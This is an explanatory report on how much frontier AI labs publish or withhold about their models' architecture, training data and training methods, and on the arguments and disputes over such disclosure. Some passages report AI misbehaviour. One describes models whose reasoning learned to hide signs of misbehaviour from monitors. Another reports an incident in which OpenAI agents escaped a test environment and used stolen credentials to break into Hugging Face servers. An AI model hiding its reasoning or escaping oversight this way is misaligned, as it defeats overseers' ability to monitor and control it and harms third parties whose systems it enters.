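# What frontier AI labs publish about how their language models are built, and what leaks

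## Three kinds of information and the ways they leave a lab

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable ones. Each lab decides, within some legal limits, how much to publish about how it built a model. Most official information comes from two kinds of document, technical reports and system cards. In a technical report, a developer explains how it built a model and how well the model performs. A system card covers capabilities, risks and safety tests, and may contain very little about how the developer built the model.

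Labs vary widely in how much they publish. With their paper *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, released everything an outsider would need to rebuild their model: the training text, the code, the logs, and copies of the model saved at intermediate points. They also reported the cost of about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs (the chips on which developers train models), which was $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a long system card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which states that the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Its section on training gives no model size or recipe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November with a separate *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

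The comparison is a little unfair, since Olmo 3 is a much less capable model and its makers have no commercial lead to protect. But OpenAI is not unusual among labs that have such a lead. Anthropic withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Fable 5, according to deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

### How developers build a model

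Developers start by collecting text and cutting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They choose an architecture, the design of the network that will process those tokens. Nearly all current models use some version of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the model weigh each token against the others around it. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random.

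Pretraining makes the weights useful. The model predicts the next token in a passage, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this repeats across trillions of tokens. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens. This took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, a stage they call midtraining. After that, they trained it on long documents.

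The pretrained model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. The developers trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm reinforces whatever earned a good score.

The $2.75 million covers only a training run with the best recipe already known. Finding the recipe costs extra, sometimes far more than the run itself. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares that figure with outside analysts' estimate that DeepSeek had spent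 well over $500 million on hardware. Not all of the difference went on research, but a rival who could learn the results without running the experiments would save a good part of it.

### Architecture, training data information and training lessons

Such a rival would want three kinds of information. *Architecture* covers a model's type and size, its layers, its attention method and any expert sub-networks. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has expert sub-networks and routes each token to a few of them, so it uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters on any given token. A competitor can use that ratio to estimate how much the model costs to run.

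*Training data information* means what a developer says about the sources, amount, mixture, filtering and licensing of its training data. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, published a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it, including a large collection of academic PDFs. Much of the raw material behind any model is public web text that a competitor could collect too, but the developer's choices about what to discard and what to repeat are harder to copy.

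*Training lessons are* what a lab learns by training models: recipes, settings, scaling results, failed attempts and fixes. The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. They also mixed instructions and samples of step-by-step reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later training. Establishing that either trick is worthwhile could take a competitor weeks of computing time. Knowing which ideas do not work also saves computing time, because a lab can skip them.

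RAND's term *algorithmic insight* cuts across these three heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better, for instance by making them more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. They sort them into three categories:

- pretraining and training-time insights, such as new architectures, training algorithms, scaling laws and methods of cleaning data;
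- post-training insights, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to steer a model;
- inference and deployment insights, which make a finished model run faster or cheaper, or get better answers out of it.

They exclude weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public. Only some information about training data therefore counts as an insight. A new way of filtering web pages does, but a list of the publishers whose archives a lab has licensed does not, although copyright holders may care much more about the list.

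### Why an idea is harder to hold than a file

RAND (2024), in an earlier study of how to protect weights, estimated that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block. A lab can also let its staff use a model without letting them read the whole file. An architecture contains far less information, more people need to know it, and an engineer can take it out of the lab just by remembering it.

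Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is. The first is size. A tuning trick that may fit in a few sentences is much easier to steal than a custom training pipeline that may need tens of thousands of lines of code. Access matters because every employee who needs an idea for daily work is another person who could leak it. The medium, whether code, a slide deck or someone's memory, determines which methods of theft could work. Observability is how easily outsiders can detect an idea from the product. Users can see that a chatbot reasons before answering, but a subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace.

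Two further properties affect an insight's value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or a competitor discovers it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable a lab's ideas are and how much information it takes to convey them. Experts at their workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to the Transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

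Stolen weights and stolen methods are also useful in different ways. Someone who steals a weights file can run the model immediately. Someone who had stolen RLHF before its inventors described it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. A stolen method is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so it may be worth billions to one recipient and very little to another.

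### What know-how is worth in computing power

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to quantify know-how in general. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

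If the computation needed for a given result halves every h months, a lab that is m months behind in know-how needs 2^(m/h) times as much computation to get the same result. With a halving time of eight months, a lab one year behind needs about 2.8 times as much, and a lab two years behind needs 8 times as much. The uncertainty also compounds, so across the confidence interval for the halving time, a lab two years behind could need anything from about 3 times to about 28 times as much.

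Progress has also been less even than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 computing budgets to a single change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from dividing computation better between model size and the amount of training data. The gains were far smaller at small computing budgets. Ho and colleagues found that growth in computing power had contributed more to overall performance than better algorithms had.

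Researchers published both of those ideas, the Transformer in 2017 and the better division, from Google's DeepMind, in 2022, so the eight-month figure largely measures knowledge that anybody could read. It is good evidence that a compact idea can be worth a lot of hardware, but much weaker evidence of the value of what a particular lab now keeps secret.

### Four routes to a rival

A competitor can learn about a lab's methods in four ways. *Disclosure* is information the developer released on purpose. A *leak* is non-public information that left the lab without its authorisation, through theft, an insider or an accident; Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 techniques that could cause one. *Reconstruction* means working out withheld details from a model's outputs, interface, weights or tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). *Independent discovery* means the competitor's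 researchers find the same thing on their own. When two labs turn out to use the same technique, any of the four could explain it.

The routes can also mix. If a lab sees that a rival's chatbot reasons at length before it answers, and spends a year experimenting to find out how to train one, it has learned the target by reconstruction and the method by independent discovery. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and their structure can reveal the architecture. A developer that publishes weights has therefore disclosed much of the architecture even if it never writes a paper.

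Permission separates disclosure from leak, but this distinction is harder to apply to people than to files. A researcher who leaves for a competitor takes her general skill with her, which isn't a leak under any sensible definition. If she tells her new colleagues the settings of her old employer's last training run, that is a leak, even though she learned them legitimately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same line, applying "without authorization" to the transfer of the insight rather than the person's access to it. A more awkward case is when she says nothing but steers her new team away from an experiment she knows will fail. This is also a leak by this definition, because non-public information has reached a rival without permission, but it leaves almost nothing for an outsider to find.

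At a conference, too, a result is a disclosure if the lab cleared it for a talk, and a leak if someone from the lab mentions it in conversation without clearance, even if they meant no harm.

Executives' remarks are harder to classify because executives can often authorise their own disclosures. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's statement that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. This is a disclosure even though the figure is missing from the system card's section on training. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also spoke for the company when he mentioned a "recipe for producing magic" in an interview with Fortune (2023), but competitors learned nothing from it. An executive who reveals a number that the lab meant to keep secret has, strictly, leaked it. Outsiders can seldom tell when this has happened, so it is safer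 to treat an executive's remark as a disclosure unless there is some sign that the lab objected.

### Withheld, partial and full

This report uses three levels of disclosure. An item is *withheld* if the developer has published nothing about it beyond what a competitor would already assume. It is *fully disclosed* if a competent rival could reproduce it from what the developer published. Anything in between is *partially disclosed*. We rate each item separately because a lab may describe its architecture in detail and say nothing about its data.

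An item's classification also depends on everything the developer has published, wherever it appeared. Judged only by the one sentence on data in its system card, Astra's training data would count as withheld. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), filed under European Union law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It gives no proportions and no list of websites, so nobody could rebuild the dataset from it. The item therefore counts as partial, near the bottom of a wide category.

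OpenAI used to publish much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3, includes tables of the model's dimensions and of its data sources, with each source's share of the training. OpenAI also admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much. But it described two of the five data sources only as collections of books from the internet. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits most of these details.

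| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | withheld |
| Layers | 96 | withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | withheld |
| Data sources | five, with the weight of each | "publicly available" and licensed data |
| Learning rate | 0.00006 | withheld |
| Chips | Nvidia V100 | withheld |

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. Sutskever told Fortune that competition was the main reason, and that safety would matter more as models grew more capable.

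The GPT-3 paper let outsiders check OpenAI's judgement. They could divide 300 billion training tokens by 175 billion parameters, get fewer than two tokens per parameter, and compare that with DeepMind's finding two years later that models of that period were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The GPT-4 report doesn't give the figures needed for this calculation. It does describe how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction used a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation and L the error. But OpenAI left out the fitted constants and drew the graph with GPT-4's computation set to 1, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computation GPT-4 took.

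## Arguments for publishing and for withholding

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving the details out of its GPT-4 report. The safety argument is the more contested of the two and has four premises: published methods speed up every developer, faster progress leaves less time for safety work, some methods make dangerous capabilities easier to reach, and nobody can take a publication back. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) set out most of this argument in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how other fields handle potentially harmful knowledge.

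### Published methods speed up every developer

Wasil and colleagues think GPT-3's release sped up the spread of similar models, partly through publicity and partly because OpenAI revealed algorithmic insights. They suggest that DeepMind's 2022 paper on how to divide computation between model size and training data may also have increased the number of organisations able to build strong language models.

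The usual objection is that rivals would have found the ideas anyway. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of chain of thought, getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and people inside OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. But anyone with access to GPT-3 could find chain of thought by trying different prompts. Far fewer organisations could rediscover a scaling law, because that takes a great many training runs.

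Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication matters less if the people a lab worries about could work out the method themselves. But they say researchers shouldn't justify publishing on the grounds that another group will soon do so, because every group could use the same excuse. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They also argue that publication most helps people capable enough to apply an idea but not to discover it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For a frontier training recipe, that probably means a well-funded lab somewhat behind the leaders.

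Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses a similar idea as a formula. The paper is about releasing weights, but the reasoning also applies to methods. Suppose a group finds a substitute for the withheld item at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and withholding makes a difference only in that case. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, an adversary would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender a 50% chance, so withholding would hold back defenders more often. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Commey also warns that the result doesn't show release is better, because release reaches opportunists who had no other route.

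### Faster progress leaves less time for safety work

Wasil and colleagues ask readers to imagine twenty labs, all within three months of the leader. Each would be under pressure to cut back on safety work to keep up. Even if 90% were careful, the other 10% might be the most likely to build and deploy something dangerous. Publishing a method therefore helps the least careful labs disproportionately and shortens the lead a careful lab could have used for safety work.

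This argument only works if the leading labs are in fact more careful than their followers, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires them to use their lead to work on safety rather than products. Commey points out that restricting access to a model protects a lab's subscription revenue and its control over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours tighter control of what it calls algorithmic secrets, notes that labs increasingly leave such insights unpublished for commercial reasons. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it does make a lab's silence poor evidence that the lab believes the argument.

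Christiano has a different objection, which is that some progress now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise arrive in a rush later, when the systems are more powerful. He guesses that if better language model agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in steps) sped up AI by one day now, later progress would be delayed by half a day. He also guesses that a day later on is worth about twice as much for safety as a day now, so the loss and the gain would cancel out. He finds any delay from 0 to 0.9 of a day plausible, so the net effect could be anywhere from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 of a day.

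Those are guesses about agents, and Christiano expects less to be given back in areas that already attract heavy investment, which surely include training methods for frontier models. His argument therefore weakens the premise much more for cheap improvements that anyone could make than for an expensive training recipe.

Extra time also helps safety researchers less if they lack the information they need. An outside researcher who finds that a model deceives its users may want to know whether the cause lies in the training data or in what the developers rewarded, but only the lab's staff can look that up. Wasil and colleagues consider this a real drawback of secrecy, since outsiders can find flaws that a lab has missed. A lab can reduce this problem by briefing selected researchers in confidence, though every briefing adds someone who could leak.

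### Some methods lower the barrier to dangerous capability

A better training method lets a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that such progress may eventually let people get around limits on computing power. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer restricted to a fixed number of chips could in two years match results that once took eight times as many.

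Opponents of withholding have often borrowed an argument from computer security that hiding a weakness does not protect anyone. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that the delay was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, and published the code, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat.

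Shevlane and Dafoe think these researchers borrowed a conclusion from computer security, a field with unusually good defences. When someone reports a software flaw, the vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. They contrast this with criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software has limits too. The Grover team found that after a detector had filtered out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

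Their framework compares what each side gains from a publication:

- Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway, and would defenders?
- Can each side understand it and put it to use?
- How many more people would work on a defence if they knew?
- Does an effective defence exist, and how much would it cost to spread?

Publishing nuclear engineering research helps attackers far more than defenders, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

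They deliberately leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing, as well as the dangers of a race. Many training methods have no particular connection with misuse. A better way of setting the learning rate, for example, makes every model slightly better at everything, including the models defenders use. For such methods, the argument about misuse is weak, and the case for withholding depends mostly on the argument about time.

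### Publication cannot be undone

A lab can publish withheld information later but can't withdraw it once it is public. Wasil and colleagues argue that this should count in favour of waiting when the consequences are very uncertain.

That is reasonable if the lab can keep the secret and waiting does no permanent harm. Wasil and colleagues give an example that casts doubt on the first condition. If 500 people know a secret and each has a 99.5% chance of keeping it, the chance that somebody leaks it is 92%. (For 100 people they give 60%, but that is the chance that nobody leaks it. The chance of a leak is 39%.) The second condition fails if millions of people rely on a model for a year while its developer conceals a flaw, because publishing the details afterwards does not undo the harm.

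### Deciding paper by paper

Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would first fill in a questionnaire covering, among other things, how the work would affect an AI race and whether a more limited release would bring the same benefits. The board would read the abstract of each proposed paper and clear most papers without a full review. For the rest, it would recommend publishing, not publishing, or publishing with details removed. At the publication rates of the time, Wasil and colleagues expected a board to fully review between three and ten decisions.

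The model for such a board comes from biology. In 2011 an American advisory board reviewed a paper on making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals, and recommended removing critical details of the method. Researchers in the field then voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year. *Science* eventually published the paper. The episode allowed time for new safety standards, but the board had no power to enforce its advice. An AI lab's internal board could be weaker still, since its members would be reviewing their employer's plans. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation, and they let each lab decide whether the board's decisions should be binding.

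They also suggest a way for scientists to get credit for work they don't publish. In 1676 Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by publishing the law as an anagram. A lab could similarly put a time-stamped paper in an encrypted repository and release it once another team publishes the same finding.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a much stricter system, in which high-risk organisations would have to submit results to a public authority before publishing them. It cites American laws that classify nuclear weapons designs by default and allow the government to block publication of some patent applications. This would take the decision about what to publish away from people with a commercial interest in it, but would give officials wide power over research.

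### What outsiders need to see

One argument for disclosure is that outsiders catch some of the mistakes people make. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this idea in computer security back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because decades of experience suggest that secrecy leads to weaker designs.

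Their example is anonymised data. Organisations once published film-viewing histories and other records with the names removed, believing that this protected people's privacy. Researchers then identified individuals in the data. Experts had voiced doubts earlier, but practice changed only after someone demonstrated the attacks. OpenAI makes a similar claim when it says it filtered Astra's training data to reduce personal information, and outsiders cannot check it directly.

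The comparison with security is limited, because Kerckhoffs was worried about enemies breaking a system, whereas a rival lab that reads a training recipe wants to build its own. In response to the worry about trade secrets, Hall and colleagues say that openness does not appear to have crippled the security industry. That may reassure people who fear that disclosure will slow innovation, but it won't reassure those who fear that innovation is already too fast.

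Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their work, and to be paid if so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that secrecy about training data can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Secrecy also makes auditing harder, because the data strongly affects how a model behaves. For example, developers can filter out text about biological threats to keep a model from learning it.

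Privacy is a reason both to disclose training data and to withhold it. A patient may want to know whether a lab trained on her medical records, but is unlikely to want the lab to publish them. Hall and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem specific to AI, because security engineers can usually examine a system's design separately from the private data that passes through it. A list of sources would meet many of the copyright holders' demands without exposing the records.

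Regulators don't necessarily need labs to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies could give sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. This would help officials who have to judge a model's safety, but not a university that wants to build on the methods or a small company that can't afford to rediscover them.

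For those last two groups, the main reasons to publish are scientific progress and less concentrated power, and the two sides conflict most directly over these. Wasil and colleagues hope to slow the spread of know-how to more developers, which advocates of openness count as a benefit. Choosing what to redact can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on whether a few leading labs are more dangerous than a larger number of less careful ones.

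### Risk information and building know-how

Most people on both sides treat information about a model's risks differently from information about how to build a stronger one, so they otherwise disagree less than they seem to. The word "capability" can obscure this distinction. When Christiano defends sharing information about capabilities, he means what existing models can and can't do, including test results and the tests themselves. He makes a "wild guess" that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration, mainly because developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate a system. He would accept revealing small improvements in agent design where they are hard to separate from the results, but he does not argue for publishing training recipes.

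On the other side of the debate, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a lab that discovers dangerous behaviour in its model should be able to warn other careful labs, even if it doesn't tell the public. But they would withhold some high-level knowledge about progress, which Christiano would probably want to share.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares AI labs to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and adverse reactions but not how they synthesise the drug. It proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A lab that restricted something would have to publicly record what kind of material it withheld, who approved the decision and when they would reconsider it. Without that record, Navaie warns, labs could use a safety exception as a cover for selective secrecy.

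Companies can also have commercial reasons to withhold information about risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and noted that good test scores help sell a model while reports of risks can invite lawsuits.

The table applies the arguments on each side to five items. The entries are inferences, and individual authors would dispute some of them. Optimiser settings, such as the learning rate, control the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

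| Item | Case for withholding | Case for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Withhold, or give a rough range; rivals can use it to estimate costs | Publish, so that outsiders can check claims about efficiency |
| Data sources | Publish a general list; keep the filtering and proportions private | Publish sources, licences and filtering, but not private records |
| Optimiser settings | Withhold; they save rivals experiments and reveal little about risk | Publish for reproducibility, though few outside checks depend on them |
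| Reinforcement learning recipe | Withhold; show relevant parts to vetted reviewers | Publish at least what the developers rewarded and penalised |
| Evaluation results | Publish, with dangerous details removed | Publish with the methods and sample transcripts |

### When a risk finding is also a training lesson

Suppose a lab trains a model to give good answers, but a bug causes the grading system to score the model's written reasoning as well. The model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and leaves out signs of misbehaviour, which would make reading it a less reliable way to monitor the model. OpenAI has disclosed a mistake of this general kind, which affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

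Such a report contains risk information, because users and auditors need to know that the model's reasoning is less trustworthy. It also helps competitors avoid the same bug, which saves them some time but makes their models easier to monitor. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria this is a good case for publication, since a fix exists and only a limited number of developers need to apply it. The lab can say what happened, which models it affected, how their behaviour changed and how it found the bug, without publishing the tasks or the full reward formula.

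Deciding whether to publish is harder if the change also made the model better at its tasks. In September 2026 the technology news site TNW (2026) covered reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company might have deliberately limited visibility into Astra's outputs to improve the model's capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If the reports were false, a detailed denial could have discouraged rivals from copying a technique that OpenAI never used. If they were true, confirming them would have shown rivals that the gain in capability was worth the loss of visibility. Even then, people who rely on a model's reasoning need to know that it has become less reliable, so the lab has a better case for withholding the technique than for withholding that fact.

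When a lab won't publish evidence, an outside reviewer can tell readers whether the missing material matters. The evaluation organisation METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

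## What labs say they will publish, and who decides

When its founders announced OpenAI in December 2015, they promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

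This was a forecast, not a rule, and OpenAI didn't specify which results it would hold back or who would decide. It also didn't mention competition as a reason for publishing less, though Sutskever called competition the main reason five years later. The Charter does promise that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Assisting the project would presumably involve sharing methods privately, on terms that OpenAI left to case-by-case agreements.

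The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but by then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a newer statement, *Our principles* (2026). According to the technology news site The Decoder, Altman reserves the right to change course and writes that the worries about releasing GPT-2's weights turned out to be overblown. OpenAI has still not gone back to publishing its methods, as the Astra system card shows. The GPT-2 dispute was about whether people would misuse one model, but publishing a training recipe would also help competitors.

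Anthropic was more specific in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. The company wrote that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It defined capability research as work that makes models better at tasks in general, including work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms. This definition covers most of what RAND calls algorithmic insights. The word "generally" allows exceptions, but Anthropic did not explain who could grant them.

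By late 2026 Anthropic was giving other reasons as well. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, said the company couldn't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The second reason is much weaker evidence of concern for safety than the 2023 statement was, since any company might give it.

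*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the unusually large jump in capability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not disclosing an important research advance. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and it interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had given them no significant help. It called this the most direct evidence it had, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were "research-sensitive".

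Anthropic's solution is to show outside evaluators more than it shows the public. In October it began giving a team from METR what it called employee-like access, and it is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Even evaluators who meet those conditions may not be free to publish what they have seen.

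### What Anthropic let METR publish

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work was bound to be hard to report publicly because the best evidence was information about training that Anthropic keeps secret.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to information at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR could see benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, look at the company's internal measurements from training, and ask its researchers what the figures meant. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. A competitor would learn a good deal from some of the material METR saw. It included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the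 computing power used in each area, and forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. It published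 a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The published part of the case relies on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

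A reader who has only the index therefore can't rule out a very small speed-up. METR could also publish the results of informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people can feel much faster without the company's models improving any faster. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers lack much of what they need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

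Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not all support the headline figure.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the details private, and that competitors could use them to speed up their research. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a method that would speed up competitors is both a trade secret and, on Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, a danger. METR did not endorse the argument, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

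An earlier discrepancy shows why an outsider's access is still useful. Brinsa writes that in August Anthropic published a report describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That correction probably would not have helped a competitor train a model.

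The extent of the redactions probably depends heavily on the subject. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside four companies would operate without permission, and it reported hardly any important redactions. An evaluator can discuss much of that risk without publishing training metrics, but it is harder to discuss the speed of a lab's research without revealing how the lab does it.

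Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but would accept them if the report could not have been released without them. He also suggests that Congress should see the full version, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This resembles the California report's argument for giving sensitive information to governments in confidence, except that a subpoena would take the choice away from the company.

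### OpenAI's dismissals

METR also features in a dispute at OpenAI over what staff may tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

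The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

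Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

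Both accounts could be partly true. A company can authorise a researcher to talk to an evaluator but forbid him to share particular documents, and a researcher can remove everything he considers sensitive but still include something his employer wanted to keep private. Without knowing what the three shared and what the policy said, outsiders can't tell whether there was a leak, or whether any leak involved architecture or training methods. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what leaks from OpenAI, but better evidence of the risk staff take when they pass information to an evaluator without being sure they have clearance.

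### How Google DeepMind reviews papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. The lab was delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Google DeepMind responded that its changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

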